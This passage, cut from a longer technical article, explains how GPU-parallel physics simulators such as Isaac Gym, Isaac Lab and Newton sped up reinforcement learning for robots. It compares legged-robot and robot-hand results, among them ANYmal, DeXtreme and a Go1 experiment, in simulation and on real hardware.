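OpenAI's training needed a cluster because processor cores (CPUs) computed the physics while GPUs updated the neural network. The chip maker NVIDIA put both jobs on one GPU. *Isaac Gym* (Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, 2021) describes the simulator and lists training times of minutes for tasks that had taken hours or days. In the same year, a team from ETH Zurich and NVIDIA used it to train ANYmal, the dog-sized robot from the first section, to climb stairs, with under 20 minutes of training. The ANYmal work is better evidence about the simulation-to-reality gap because the team ran its policy on the real robot, whereas NVIDIA tested its best-known result, a hand turning a cube, only in simulation.

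### The copying bottleneck

In a conventional setup, every simulated step goes through the same cycle:

1. The GPU runs the policy network and produces an action for each environment.
2. The computer copies the actions to main memory.
3. CPU cores turn the actions into motor commands and advance the physics.
4. CPU cores compute the observations and rewards from the new state.
5. The computer copies these to the GPU, where the learner stores them and the policy chooses the next actions.

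*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that the copying can take up to 50 times as long as the GPU's own processing. The CPU also limits how many environments can run at once. With one environment per thread, a 64-core processor with two threads per core handles at most 128, while a GPU can handle thousands.

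Moving only the physics to the GPU, as NVIDIA's researchers did in 2018, does not solve the problem. Their programs still read the robot's state and sent commands through the CPU, so data crossed between the two chips four times per step: the physical state went to the CPU, observations and rewards came back, actions went to the CPU, and motor commands came back.

Isaac Gym keeps all of this data in GPU memory. Its physics engine, PhysX, writes the state of every environment into a few large tables. One table has a row for each joint, holding its position and speed. ANYmal has 12 joints, so 4,096 copies fill 49,152 rows. The training program reads these tables as PyTorch tensors, the standard array format in machine learning, without copying them. It computes the rewards for all the robots in one operation, passes the observations to the policy network, and writes the resulting actions into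 another table that PhysX reads at the next step. When some robots fall, the program writes new starting positions into their rows while the others continue.

All the copies share one simulated scene because a GPU works best on many objects at once, and a filter stops robots in different environments from colliding. Each copy can still have its own masses, friction and motor stiffness, so the design suits domain randomisation.

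### What one GPU could train

Makoviychuk and colleagues measured training times on a single A100, a data-centre GPU. A simple four-legged creature learned to run in 20 seconds, and ANYmal learned to follow speed commands on flat ground in under two minutes. For other tasks they could compare with earlier work:

| Task | Time in Isaac Gym | Earlier time and hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated humanoid learns to run | Under 4 minutes | About four times as long, with NVIDIA's 2018 GPU simulator |
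| Animated humanoid imitates recorded human motion | About 6 minutes | About 30 hours on 16 CPU cores |
| Shadow Hand turns a cube to 20 targets in a row, policy without memory | Under 1 hour | About 30 hours on OpenAI's cluster |
| Shadow Hand turns a cube to 37 targets in a row, policy with memory | Just under 6 hours | About 17 hours on OpenAI's cluster |

The hand results are averages over five training runs, while OpenAI published one run. The fastest Isaac Gym run with memory took 2.5 hours. NVIDIA's software also improved quickly. When NVIDIA announced the preview version, it reported that the cube task took about 10 hours.

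The thirtyfold speed-up in the third row applies to the policy without memory, a kind that did far worse on OpenAI's real hand than a policy with memory. For the policy with memory, the kind that transferred, the speed-up was about threefold, although training used one GPU instead of OpenAI's whole cluster.

Makoviychuk and colleagues ran the hand only in simulation. Like OpenAI, they varied the cube's size, masses, friction, joint stiffness and damping, and added noise to observations and actions. But they left out two of OpenAI's randomisations, action delay and motor backlash (the slack that a motor must take up before a joint moves). OpenAI's experiment suggests that this matters. Without the group of randomisations that contained both effects, its policy learned faster in simulation but did far worse on the real hand. The Isaac Gym task was therefore probably somewhat easier than OpenAI's,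 which makes Isaac Gym's training time look better in comparison, and nobody knows how its policies would have done on the real hand.

NVIDIA did have some evidence from hardware. The team remotely tested a policy on a real TriFinger, a robot with three fingers of three joints each. The policy had to pick up a cube and move it to a given position and orientation, and it succeeded in 55% of attempts.

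### Thirty-four days of walking in twenty minutes

Rudin and colleagues trained ANYmal to cross slopes, stairs, rough ground and scattered obstacles while following commands for speed and direction. The policy ran fifty times a second. Its inputs were the speed and tilt of the body, the positions and speeds of the joints, its previous action, and 108 measurements of the height of the ground around the robot. It output a target position for each joint, which a simple controller converted to torque.

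They used PPO, the on-policy method from the first section. The amount of data that it collects for one update is the batch size:

$$B = n_{\text{robots}}\times n_{\text{steps}} = 4{,}096\times 24 = 98{,}304$$

Training took 1,500 updates, so the robots together took about 147 million steps. At 50 steps per simulated second, that is about 34 days of simulated walking, or 12 minutes per robot. The whole run finished in under 20 minutes on one workstation GPU, about 2,500 times faster than real time, including the time spent on learning.

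The difficulty of the terrain rose automatically, as in a video game. Every robot started at one of the lower levels. Steps were 5 centimetres high at the lowest level and 20 at the highest. A robot that walked off the edge of its 8-metre square moved up a level at its next start, and one that covered less than half the distance its speed command required moved down. Robots that finished the top level restarted at a random one so that the policy would not forget easier terrain. The team could judge the policy by how the thousands of robots were spread across the levels, and did not need a separate program to choose the difficulty. After 500 updates the robots could cross slopes and go down stairs, and after 1,000 they had reached the hardest level of every terrain.

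Short collection windows exposed a problem that CPU training had mostly hidden. Each robot restarted after 20 seconds, or about 42 updates, even if it was still walking well. PPO relies on a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. The critic's input did not include the time remaining, so it could not predict the loss of all future reward at a restart. When an episode ended only because time had run out, Rudin and colleagues added the critic's own prediction of future reward. This raised the total reward by roughly 10 to 20%.

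### Why too many robots hurt learning

More robots give more data per second, but Rudin and colleagues found that the policy got worse beyond some number of robots. They tested 128 to 16,384 robots at three fixed batch sizes (49,152, 98,304 and 196,608) and trained each combination five times for 1,500 updates. They turned off the increase in terrain difficulty for this test, because better policies would have faced harder ground and scored lower. As a reference, they trained 20,000 robots with 50 steps each, a batch of one million, which produced the best policy but took much longer.

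With a fixed batch, more robots means fewer steps per robot. At 98,304 samples, 128 robots take 768 steps each, or about 15 seconds of walking. With 4,096 robots, each takes 24 steps, or 0.48 seconds, and with 16,384 robots, each takes 6 steps, or 0.12 seconds. Reward dropped sharply at high robot counts, and the team puts this down to the short time each robot is observed.

The reason lies in how PPO judges an action. It first compares each reward with what the critic expected, and then adds up these surprises over the following steps:

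$$\delta_t = R_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

$V$ is the critic's prediction and $\hat A_t$ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action was than expected. Rudin and colleagues set $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.95$, so each later prediction error counts about 6% less than the one before. The sum stops when the collection window ends. For the first action in a 24-step window, the available terms carry about 77% of the weight of an unlimited sum, compared with 31% in a 6-step window. The critic's prediction covers the rest, and it is inaccurate early in training. If a robot puts a foot down badly and falls a third of a second later, a 6-step window, which lasts 0.12 seconds, ends before the fall.

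Using too few robots also hurts training, though less. Consecutive steps are 20 milliseconds apart and almost the same, so a few robots walking for a long time provide less varied data than many robots walking briefly.

Training time fell almost in proportion to the number of robots up to about 4,000, and more slowly after that. Rudin and colleagues concluded that 2,048 to 4,096 robots with a batch of about 100,000 or 200,000 gave the best trade-off for this task. Makoviychuk and colleagues found a similar limit for the running humanoid. Training was fastest with 4,096 copies and 32 steps each. With more copies, training slowed and the gaits got worse. When they doubled the number of steps, the humanoid learned to walk even with 16,384 copies.

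### Larger batches after 2021

Letting the batch grow with the number of robots would avoid the short window, but Singla, Agarwal and Pathak (2024) found in *SAPG* that PPO's final performance stops improving beyond a certain batch size, even where a better policy exists. They attribute this to duplication. PPO draws each action at random from a bell curve around the policy's preferred action, so most draws land near the centre, and with tens of thousands of environments, many of them try nearly the same thing.

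Their method, split and aggregate policy gradients (SAPG), divides the environments among several policies. In their experiments, they divided 24,576 environments among one leader policy and five followers, 4,096 each. All six share most of one network, but each has its own short list of learned numbers, so they behave differently. The followers learn only from their own data. The leader learns from its own data and an equal amount drawn from the followers. Since the leader did not choose the followers' actions, the method weights each action by how likely the leader would have been to choose it, relative to the follower that did.

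They tested SAPG on simulated tasks for a 16-joint hand mounted on a 7-joint arm. The scores below are average successes per episode after 20 billion steps, which took 48 to 60 hours on one GPU. The middle column gives the scores for DexPBT, a method that trains several policies separately and regularly replaces the worst with altered copies of the best.

| Task | PPO | DexPBT | SAPG |
|---|---|---|---|
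| Lift an object and hold it at a target | 1.3 | 31.9 | 35.7 |
| Throw an object into a bucket | 16.8 | 19.2 | 23.7 |
| Lift an object and turn it to a target orientation | 2.9 | 23.2 | 38.6 |
| The same with two arms | 1.7 | 14.5 | 28.6 |

*Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) showed that PPO's poor scores came partly from the minibatch size. PPO splits each batch of data into minibatches and updates the network once per minibatch. Singla and colleagues had increased the minibatch to 98,304 samples when they increased the number of environments. With 16 steps per environment, that left only four minibatches per pass through the data. Beukman and colleagues returned the minibatch to 16,384, the default for several Isaac Gym tasks, which gives 24 minibatches per pass. PPO then did much better and the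 difference between it and SAPG shrank, although SAPG improved too.

Beukman and colleagues treat each PPO update as one step of a noisy search. If the step is large compared with the noise in the data, the policy jumps around a good solution without settling on it. More environments reduce the noise and also make each step smaller, because PPO limits how far the policy may move from the one that collected the data. With this approach, they trained with more than a million environments on 128 GPUs, and performance kept rising for up to a trillion steps, whereas the standard setup had stalled before ten billion. However, they tested it in Kinetix, a two-dimensional physics game that generates a new task for nearly every environment. A thousand copies of ANYmal on the same staircase offer much less variety. It isn't settled whether the result carries over to robot-like tasks, and *Rethinking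 Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes SAPG as the state of the art.

All of these scores come from simulation. In the terms of the first section, better use of large batches reduces the performance lost to incomplete training but not the performance lost to an inaccurate simulator. A later section describes an experiment that varied the number of environments and then tested the policies on a real robot.

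### What carried the policy onto the robot

Rudin and colleagues made four additions to the simulation so that the policy would work on the real ANYmal:

| Addition | What they did |
|---|---|
| Learned actuator model | A small recurrent network, fitted following the method of Hwangbo and colleagues, computes the torque that each real motor would deliver |
| Sensor noise | Random errors on most observations, at levels based on data from the robot: for example up to 0.01 radians for joint positions, 1.5 radians per second for joint speeds and 10 centimetres for ground heights |
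| Friction | Each robot gets its own friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.25 |
| Pushes | Every 10 seconds, a shove that changes the body's speed by up to 1 metre per second along each horizontal axis |

None of these depends on running thousands of simulated robots, and each had a precedent in slower work. The team did not remove them one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The strongest evidence for the actuator model comes from Hwangbo and colleagues, whose policies trained without it could not take a single step on an earlier ANYmal.

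The actuator model also limited the speed of the simulator. Throughput is highest with the longest physics step that stays stable. The rest of the simulation could have tolerated a longer step, but the actuator network became unstable with steps longer than 5 milliseconds, so the simulator had to compute four physics steps for every decision of the policy. The team accepted the slower simulation for the sake of accuracy.

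Elsewhere it simplified the physics for speed. Detecting contacts takes a large share of the computing time, so the simulated robot could touch things only with its feet, shanks, knees and body. This probably matters little for walking, but simulating a robot that squeezes through a narrow gap or falls on its side would require contacts for its other parts too.

Fast training also helped transfer indirectly, by allowing more rounds of correction to shrink the performance gap. The policy always found a trotting gait, but it often dragged a leg or held its body unreasonably high or low, so the team had to adjust the weights of the reward terms until the gait suited the real robot. Rudin and colleagues say that the fast pipeline let them do many training runs and remove everything inessential from the setup. Other policies that also used terrain measurements had taken 82 to 120 hours to train,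 whereas at 20 minutes per run a team can try dozens of reward settings in a day. The team did not count the rounds of correction or measure how much each one helped.

### What still failed

The policy ran on the real ANYmal with no further training and no filter between its output and the motors. The robot walked up and down stairs and stepped over obstacles. But it had to build its map of the ground from laser scans as it walked, and Rudin and colleagues call this map "far from perfect". The policy was less robust on the robot than in simulation, mostly at high speeds, so they capped speed commands at 0.6 metres per second. In their simulated tests, the robot was commanded to walk forward at 0.75 metres per second, and it climbed 20-centimetre steps almost every time.

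The simulator added errors of up to 10 centimetres to the ground heights. This was not enough, probably because each of the 108 measurements got its own random error, and a network can average such errors out. But when the robot misjudges its own position, the whole map shifts in one direction, and a step appears several centimetres from where it is. At higher speed the robot also has less time to recover from a misplaced foot. Simulating more robots would not have helped, because they all had the same simple model of map errors.

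Rudin and colleagues suggested a remedy from a separate ANYmal study, also co-authored by Marco Hutter of ETH Zurich. In that study, a "teacher" policy with perfect information first learns the task and then trains a "student" policy that has only imperfect sensors. The resulting policy was far more robust in bad conditions but took 120 hours to train. Rudin and colleagues planned to combine the two approaches. They said they were aiming for a usable policy in record training time, not the most robust one.

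"Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning" includes photographs and video of the real robot but no success rate for it, so the gap between simulated and real performance can't be quantified. The closest thing to a measurement is the limit of 0.6 metres per second on the real robot's commanded speed.

### NVIDIA's claim that its simulator closes the gap

Around the same time, NVIDIA was promoting Isaac Sim, a broader robot simulator with realistic images. In a post written ahead of a release scheduled for May 2021, NVIDIA announced that training in Isaac Sim "Closes the Sim2Real Gap". It argued that training will succeed if the randomised simulations are broad enough to cover the real world, and that developers can run a real robot and its virtual twin side by side, each mirroring the other, to observe and reduce the differences. NVIDIA gave no measurements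 in the post and didn't attribute the result to simulation speed.

Like the theorem of Chen and colleagues in the previous section, the first argument holds only if the real system lies within the range of simulators, which is hard to ensure. ANYmal's developers varied the ground heights, friction and pushes, but still had to slow the robot down because of a mapping error they had not modelled. TriFinger's 55% came from a policy trained with domain randomisation in NVIDIA's own simulator. Both robots did useful things on hardware that they had learned entirely in simulation, which is a real achievement, but this narrowed the gap without closing it.

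The second argument is sounder, since comparing a real robot with its simulated version is a form of system identification. But engineers still have to collect the real data and correct the simulator, however fast it runs.

### After Isaac Gym

NVIDIA's *Isaac Gym* page now marks the software as deprecated and directs developers to its successor, Isaac Lab. According to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Isaac Gym Preview 4 incompatible with RTX 5080 (Blackwell SM_120)*, the last version's closed-source physics library cannot run on the RTX 5080, and NVIDIA will not update it. Rudin and colleagues released their training code, but repeating their experiment in the original simulator requires an older graphics card.

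Isaac Lab includes many of the features that the ANYmal team had to add by hand. *Isaac Lab* (2025) explains that research groups kept rewriting the same tools, so NVIDIA's engineers included actuator models, sensors that update at different rates, and tools for domain randomisation. The simulator can also model cloth and soft bodies, which Isaac Gym's engine did not offer, and render camera images for thousands of environments. Part of the old bottleneck remained in 2025. Robot states and commands stayed on the GPU, but programs had to go through the CPU to set friction, masses and joint properties, which are the properties that domain randomisation changes.

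Isaac Lab originally ran only on the PhysX physics engine, but it can now also run on Newton, an open-source engine that NVIDIA developed with Google DeepMind and Disney Research. The three contributed Newton to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, in September 2025 (Linux Foundation, 2025). Version 1.0 followed in March 2026 (Çelebi, 2026). Newton contains several solvers, or methods for computing motion and contact. One is MuJoCo Warp, a GPU version of the MuJoCo engine that OpenAI had used for its robot hand. According to NVIDIA's *Announcing Newton, an Open-Source Physics Engine for Robotics Simulation*, Newton works with both Isaac Lab and MuJoCo Playground, a separate framework for training robots on GPUs.

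Some of the work on Newton directly concerns its accuracy. According to NVIDIA's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics*, two partners are involved. Lightwheel, a simulation company, is helping to calibrate the solvers, and Toyota Research Institute is working on how the engine models contact, which was one of the largest sources of error described in the first section.

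In November 2026 NVIDIA presented Isaac Lab 3.0 at the Conference on Robot Learning. According to NVIDIA's announcement, *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), the new version with Newton trained at up to 2.5 times the throughput of version 2.3 with PhysX on a benchmark in which a robot hand works from camera images. Docca also calls accurate physics critical to transferring skills to a real robot, a more careful position than NVIDIA's 2021 headline.

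The more useful change for narrowing the gap may be that the same robot and task can now run on either engine. NVIDIA's developer guide, *Migrating to Isaac Lab 3.0*, describes how the software automatically picks the version of each robot or object that matches the engine. A team can train a policy in PhysX and test it in Newton before risking the hardware, which would expose a policy that depends on the quirks of one engine. In *PolySim*, a humanoid trained in one simulator had a 10% success rate in another.

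Some developers are also automating the work of correcting their simulators. Docca describes MicroAGI, a company that teaches a robot arm to swap Ethernet cables by improving a large pretrained robot model with reinforcement learning in Isaac Lab 3.0 and Newton. The company uses AI agents to build and calibrate the simulated environments.

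## DeXtreme: the robot-hand task trained on GPUs and run on hardware

Isaac Gym's developers trained a simulated hand to turn a cube in hours on one GPU, but they never ran that policy on a real hand. *DeXtreme* (2022), by Ankur Handa and an NVIDIA team that included several of those developers, describes a policy trained entirely in Isaac Gym that turned a cube in a real Allegro Hand. The task and the scoring rule came from OpenAI. The score is the number of random target orientations the hand reaches in a row, each to within 0.4 radians. OpenAI's experiment and *DeXtreme* are the closest pair to a before-and-after test of GPU simulation on this task, although much else changed between them.

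### A cheaper hand and three cameras

The Allegro Hand has four fingers and 16 joints, each with its own motor, and the team fixed it rigidly at the wrist. The tendon-driven Shadow Hand that OpenAI used costs about ten times as much. *ISyHand* (Richardson, Grüninger and colleagues, 2025) lists the Allegro at 17,000 US dollars and notes that tendons make a hand harder to control because they interact and need calibration. The Allegro is therefore probably easier to simulate too.

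The DeXtreme policy used no motion capture, while OpenAI's policies all needed it at least for the fingertips. At each step it received 50 numbers: the estimated position and orientation of the cube, the target, its own previous action, and the joint angles from the hand's built-in sensors. Like OpenAI's best policies, it was a recurrent network with a memory.

Three ordinary colour cameras watched a 6.5-centimetre cube with coloured, lettered stickers. Software turned their images into a position and orientation in three steps:

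1. A neural network found the cube in each image and marked its eight corners.
2. For each camera, a standard geometric method worked out which cube position would put the corners there. The program ignored any camera whose answer did not fit the corners that the network had marked.
3. The program combined the remaining views into three-dimensional corner positions and fitted a model of the cube to them.

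The network learned from five million simulated images with random lighting, camera positions and visual defects. Rendering them took just under a day. On simulated test images, the average error was 5.3 degrees in orientation and between 2 and 7 millimetres along each axis. The team could not measure the error on the real hand because they had no motion capture to compare with.

DeXtreme used the real hand to improve the network. When the network's estimates were unreliable for some arrangement of cube and fingers, the team recreated that arrangement in the simulator and rendered many more images of it and close variations.

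### Forty-two years of practice on eight GPUs

Eight A40 data-centre GPUs each simulated 16,384 hands, for a total of 131,072, and together produced about 700,000 steps per second. With manually chosen randomisation ranges, training took about 32 hours and 42 years of simulated experience. OpenAI's 2018 policy took 50 hours and about 100 simulated years.

These figures imply that eight GPUs produced about 1.3 years of experience per hour, which is less than the 2 years per hour of OpenAI's cluster. The saving was in the amount of hardware. The DeXtreme team estimated what each run would have cost at Amazon's cloud prices in October 2022:

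| Training run | Hardware | Time | Estimated cost (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2018, manual ranges | 384 servers with 16 cores each, 8 GPUs | 50 hours | 14,280 |
| OpenAI 2019, automatic ranges | 400 servers with 32 cores each, 32 GPUs | 13.8 days | 215,685 |
| DeXtreme, manual ranges | 8 GPUs | 34 hours | 554 |
| DeXtreme, automatic ranges | 8 GPUs | 60 hours | 977 |

With manually set randomization ranges, the cost fell about 26-fold, while wall-clock training time fell by only a third. The 2019 estimate is probably too high because it assumes OpenAI's usual hardware for the block task, but OpenAI reported training that policy at a quarter of its usual scale.

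### Automatic randomisation for thousands of hands at once

Automatic domain randomisation widens the range of a simulation parameter when the policy performs well at the edge of that range. OpenAI had spread this work over many machines. DeXtreme rewrote the method to run on one GPU for all of its simulated hands at once.

On each GPU, 40% of the hands tested the edges of the ranges, while the other 60% drew every property from within the current ranges. The rules for moving an edge were close to OpenAI's. The program averaged the success counts of 256 episodes at each edge, compared with OpenAI's 240. It narrowed a range when the average fell below 5, whereas OpenAI did so at 10 or fewer. After changing a range, the program deleted the old counts because they came from the previous range.

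Each GPU kept its own set of ranges, which avoided communication between GPUs. The algorithm adjusts each property separately, so the final ranges depend on which ones happen to widen first. Using eight independent sets partly made up for this weakness by training the policy on several combinations of extremes.

Running on a GPU also forced some compromises. Isaac Gym could not change collision shapes during a run, so the ranges for sizes and masses stayed fixed. It also could not give each hand its own gravity, so all the hands shared one value, which changed every 720 steps. OpenAI had disturbed the policy's commands with a new random neural network in every episode, but thousands of separate networks would have wasted memory. The DeXtreme team instead used one network for all the hands and switched off a different random part of it for each hand.

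Some ranges grew far beyond the starting guesses. The multiplier on the cube's friction began between 0.3 and 0.9 and ended between 0.01 and 1.6. The highest chance per step that a new cube position would arrive late rose from 5% to 47%. To prepare the policy for sudden jumps in the camera estimate when fingers hid the cube, the team also replaced the estimate in simulation with a random position and orientation in up to 30% of steps.

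### Scores in simulation and on the real hand

DeXtreme tested each kind of policy in ten trials a day on three days, because wear, temperature and lighting change how the hand behaves. OpenAI ran ten trials per policy and stopped each at 50 successes, a limit DeXtreme did not have. The table pools the 30 DeXtreme trials for each kind of policy and gives consecutive successes throughout.

| Policy | Cube tracking | Mean in simulation | Mean on the hand | Median on the hand | Worst and best trial |
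|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2018, manual | Motion capture | 43.4 | 18.8 | 13 | 1 and 50 |
| OpenAI 2018, manual, wrist locked | Motion capture | 44.2 | 26.4 | 28.5 | 9 and 50 |
| OpenAI 2018, manual | Cameras | 30.0 | 15.2 | 11.5 | 1 and 46 |
| OpenAI 2019, automatic, two weeks | Motion capture | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 | – |
| OpenAI 2019, automatic, months | Motion capture | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 | – |
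| DeXtreme, manual | Cameras | about 35 | 12.2 | 10 | 0 and 35 |
| DeXtreme, automatic | Cameras | 38.4 | 25.1 | 17 | 1 and 112 |

The automatic policy had a higher mean on its worst day (20.8 successes per trial) than the manual policy on its best (14.8). The medians are less clear, because the manual policy's median on its best day was 14.5, higher than the automatic policy's on two of its three days. Much of the difference in the means comes from a few very long runs. On the day of the record run of 112 successes, two of the ten trials produced 173 of the 278 successes.

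If every DeXtreme trial had stopped at 50 consecutive successes, as OpenAI's did, the policy trained with automatic domain randomization would have averaged 21.4. That is better than OpenAI's 2018 camera policy, but worse than its locked-wrist policy and the one it trained for months, both of which used motion capture.

A cube that sweeps past the target can count as a success even if the camera estimate is slightly wrong. To check for this, the team also ran trials in which the cube had to stay within the tolerance for ten consecutive frames. In these trials, the daily means fell to about 16 to 21. The policy had not been trained to hold the cube still, so part of the drop reflects a harder task.

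### What the comparison supports

The cost clearly fell, but there is little sign that the performance gap shrank. OpenAI's camera policy achieved about 15 fewer successes on the real hand than in simulation. The drop was about 13 for DeXtreme's automatic policy, or 17 if its real trials are capped at 50, and about 23 for its manual policy. These comparisons are rough, since Handa and colleagues caution that simulated scores from different physics engines and hands are not directly comparable.

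Several other conditions also changed, some in DeXtreme's favour and some against:

| What changed | OpenAI 2018 | DeXtreme | Likely effect on DeXtreme's real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingers | Five, with tendons | Four, with a motor at each joint | Unclear: easier to simulate, but one finger fewer |
| Wrist | Movable in most tests | Fixed | Higher, judging by OpenAI's test with a locked wrist |
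| Targets | One face pointing straight up | Any orientation | Lower |
| Tolerance in training | 0.4 radians | 0.1 radians | Higher, because the policy practised a stricter task |
| Tolerance in tests | 0.4 radians | 0.4 radians | None |
| End of a trial | After 50 successes at most | No maximum | Higher mean, same median |

The comparison within DeXtreme is cleaner, because the hand, cameras, simulator and GPUs stayed the same. With automatic randomisation, the mean on the real hand rose from 12.2 to 25.1. However, the automatic policy trained for 60 hours and the other for 34, and deeper networks appear in the project's log just before the record run.

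The manual policy had the benefits of GPU simulation but scored no higher on hardware than OpenAI's camera policy had in 2018. Greater variety in training therefore explains the improvement better than faster physics does. OpenAI's own matched test of the two kinds of randomisation is consistent with this. Faster physics helped by making that variety feasible. He and Xu take a similar view of robot learning in general, crediting GPU physics with making existing remedies for the gap more practical.

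Cheaper training also allowed more rounds of correction. The log lists the longest run on the real hand at each stage of 2022:

| Date | Longest run | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March | 10 | Manual ranges |
| 21 June | 20 | Wider manual ranges |
| 26 July | 31 | Larger networks |
| 27 July | 43 | Random cube positions and the random network |
| 20 August | 70 | Automatic ranges |
| 30 August | 112 | Automatic ranges and deeper networks |

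A record is a noisy measure, since it can only rise as the number of trials grows. But the sequence shows that the team used its computing on repeated changes to the simulation and the network, and tested each change on hardware.

Few studies can be checked even this closely. He and Xu graded the main claim in each of 185 robot-learning papers. Only 15 of the claims had both a controlled comparison and a measure of spread, and He and Xu found no independent replication that met their definition.

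### How the hand failed

The manual policies often got stuck with the cube wedged in a position they could not recover from. The automatic policies escaped from such positions, but they tended to wrap the hand's fingers around the cube, which hid the letters from all three cameras and made the position estimate unreliable.

The cameras also gave inaccurate position estimates. When the team replayed recorded real positions in the simulator, the cube sometimes overlapped the fingers, which is physically impossible. These errors kept the team from calibrating the cube's physical properties against real data, so part of the reality gap stayed unmeasured.

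Policies trained with identical randomisation but different random seeds behaved quite differently on the real hand. The team suspects that many policies score about the same in simulation and differ only on hardware. If so, more simulation cannot identify the best one, and the candidates have to be tested on the real hand.

Hardware tests were slow. Ribbon cables in the fingers broke or burned, and smoke once came out of the hand. After 10 to 15 trials, the hand had to sit idle for several hours. Most of the reported trials took place with a loose connection in the thumb, so the scores may understate what the policy could do on an undamaged hand. Tape left on the palm from another project added friction that stopped the cube from sliding, and the fingers pushed harder to free it. The team reports these observations as practical experience and did not test them in controlled experiments.

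### In-hand manipulation in 2025 and 2026

Training has become much faster since DeXtreme, but scores on real hands have not risen with it. *MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2025) describes a cube policy trained in 30 minutes on two consumer GPUs. The setup used a single camera and the LEAP Hand, which has 16 joints and costs about 2,000 dollars. In ten real trials, the policy averaged 7.1 successes, with a median of 3.5 and a best run of 27. Most often the cube got wedged between the fingers and the palm, and less often the thumb and index finger locked together because the low-cost hardware flexes. Zakka and colleagues think that more cameras and more accurate collision shapes would help, and neither depends on training speed.

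Like the ANYmal team, they value short training runs because they can then adjust the reward more times. With such runs, they put policies on six different robots in under eight weeks.

A later result on the LEAP Hand was even lower. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) reports ten real trials per method, after system identification of the whole setup. The best policy averaged 2.0 consecutive successes. A policy trained on several kinds of hand averaged 1.1 and had no successes in six of its ten trials.

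Better images seem to help more than faster training. *ViserDex* (Bhardwaj, Wilder-Smith and colleagues, 2026) rendered its training images with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small, soft-edged coloured blobs. In difficult visual conditions, the resulting position estimator beat estimators trained on conventionally rendered images. With one colour camera, the system turned five different objects on a real hand, including under challenging lighting. The benchmark site Wizwand, on its page *In-hand reorientation on Real-world objects Mean*, lists a mean of 37.6 consecutive successes for ViserDex in normal light and 25.4 in adverse light. Both are at least as high as DeXtreme's mean with three cameras, although the comparison is loose because the objects differ.

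Other groups avoid the camera problem. *Learning Robust Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation from Joint Sensors with Proprioceptive Transformer* (2026) describes a policy that rotates a cube using only the joint sensors of the 17-joint ORCA hand. A teacher policy first learned the task in 8,192 parallel environments, with access to the cube's exact position. The final policy then learned to imitate the teacher from noisy joint readings alone.

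Researchers have also returned to using real data. In *DexNDM*, Liu et al. (2026) fitted a joint-by-joint neural model of the hand's dynamics to data that the real hand collected with little human help. A single policy could then rotate animal figures, very small objects and objects more than five times as long as they are wide, with the wrist at various angles. According to the abstract, the reality gap had limited earlier work to simple shapes, a narrow range of sizes and fixed wrist positions.

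*SERNF* (2026) describes a more direct remedy, continuing to train on the real robot. The team first trained a policy for the ORCA hand, with the palm facing down, in Isaac Lab with domain randomisation. The gap was still large, so they added seven 15-minute rounds of practice on the hardware, with one point of reward for each quarter turn of the cube.

Comparisons between methods are also becoming fairer. *DexSim2Real* (2026) compares several methods, including DeXtreme's, on a real Allegro Hand and gives each simulation-trained method the same simulator, learning algorithm and 48 GPU-hours. A comparison between OpenAI and DeXtreme lacks those controls. The budget is tight, however, at a tenth of the 480 GPU-hours that DeXtreme's automatic policy used.

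*Aero Hand Open* (2026) presents a tendon-driven hand and a simulator model fitted to it. Even after the fitting, the simulated fingers respond faster than the real ones, so a policy trained on this model learns with a faster hand than the real one. The cables of the index, middle and ring fingers took 90 milliseconds to complete most of a commanded movement in simulation and 120 on the real hand. For the cable that bends the base of the thumb, the times were 40 and 80 milliseconds.

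## A four-legged robot trained with 128 or 8,192 simulated copies

OpenAI's experiment and DeXtreme differed in too many ways to show the effect of simulating more hands. As, Tirumala and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*. They trained one policy with 128 simulated copies of a four-legged robot and another with 8,192 copies of the same robot, then ran both policies on the real machine.

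### The experiment

The robot was a Unitree Go1, which has three joints in each leg. It had to walk on flat ground and follow joystick commands for forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. The team took the simulated task from MuJoCo Playground, the GPU framework that also produced the LEAP Hand policy in the previous section. Zakka and colleagues report that its walking tasks randomise ground friction, payload mass, each part's centre of mass, the inertia that the motors add to the joints, small errors in joint calibration, and sensor noise.

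As and colleagues trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method. Its critic estimates the return that will follow if the robot takes a given action in a given state. The actor, which is the policy, learns to choose actions with high estimated returns. Because SAC reuses past steps from a replay buffer, it is more practical than PPO for continued learning on a real robot, where every step takes real time.

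SAC needed one change to work with thousands of copies, which was to update its networks more often. Common implementations update them once each time all the copies advance by a step. With ten copies that means one update per ten new steps of data, but with 8,192 copies it means one per 8,192, which is too few for the networks to learn enough from the data. The team tested from 4 to 128 updates per parallel step, with five random seeds for each value. More updates improved performance up to a point that depended on the task, and beyond that they only made training take longer.

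The policies trained with 128 and 8,192 copies scored about the same in simulation. But on the real Go1, the 128-copy policy was less stable and received much less reward, while the 8,192-copy policy transferred well with no further training.

As and colleagues conclude that robust transfer needs on the order of a thousand randomised copies. Their data support a narrower claim, because they tested only 128 and 8,192 copies, on one robot, with one task and one algorithm. The improvement could begin at 500 copies or at 5,000. They normally repeat each real-robot experiment with three random seeds, which is enough to show a large difference but not to measure it precisely.

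Using 8,192 copies instead of 128 increases the variety of simulated robots, and it also gives each batch of data a wider range of body positions and commands. Training 8,192 copies that shared only 128 sets of physical properties would separate these two effects.

### Why the number of copies could matter

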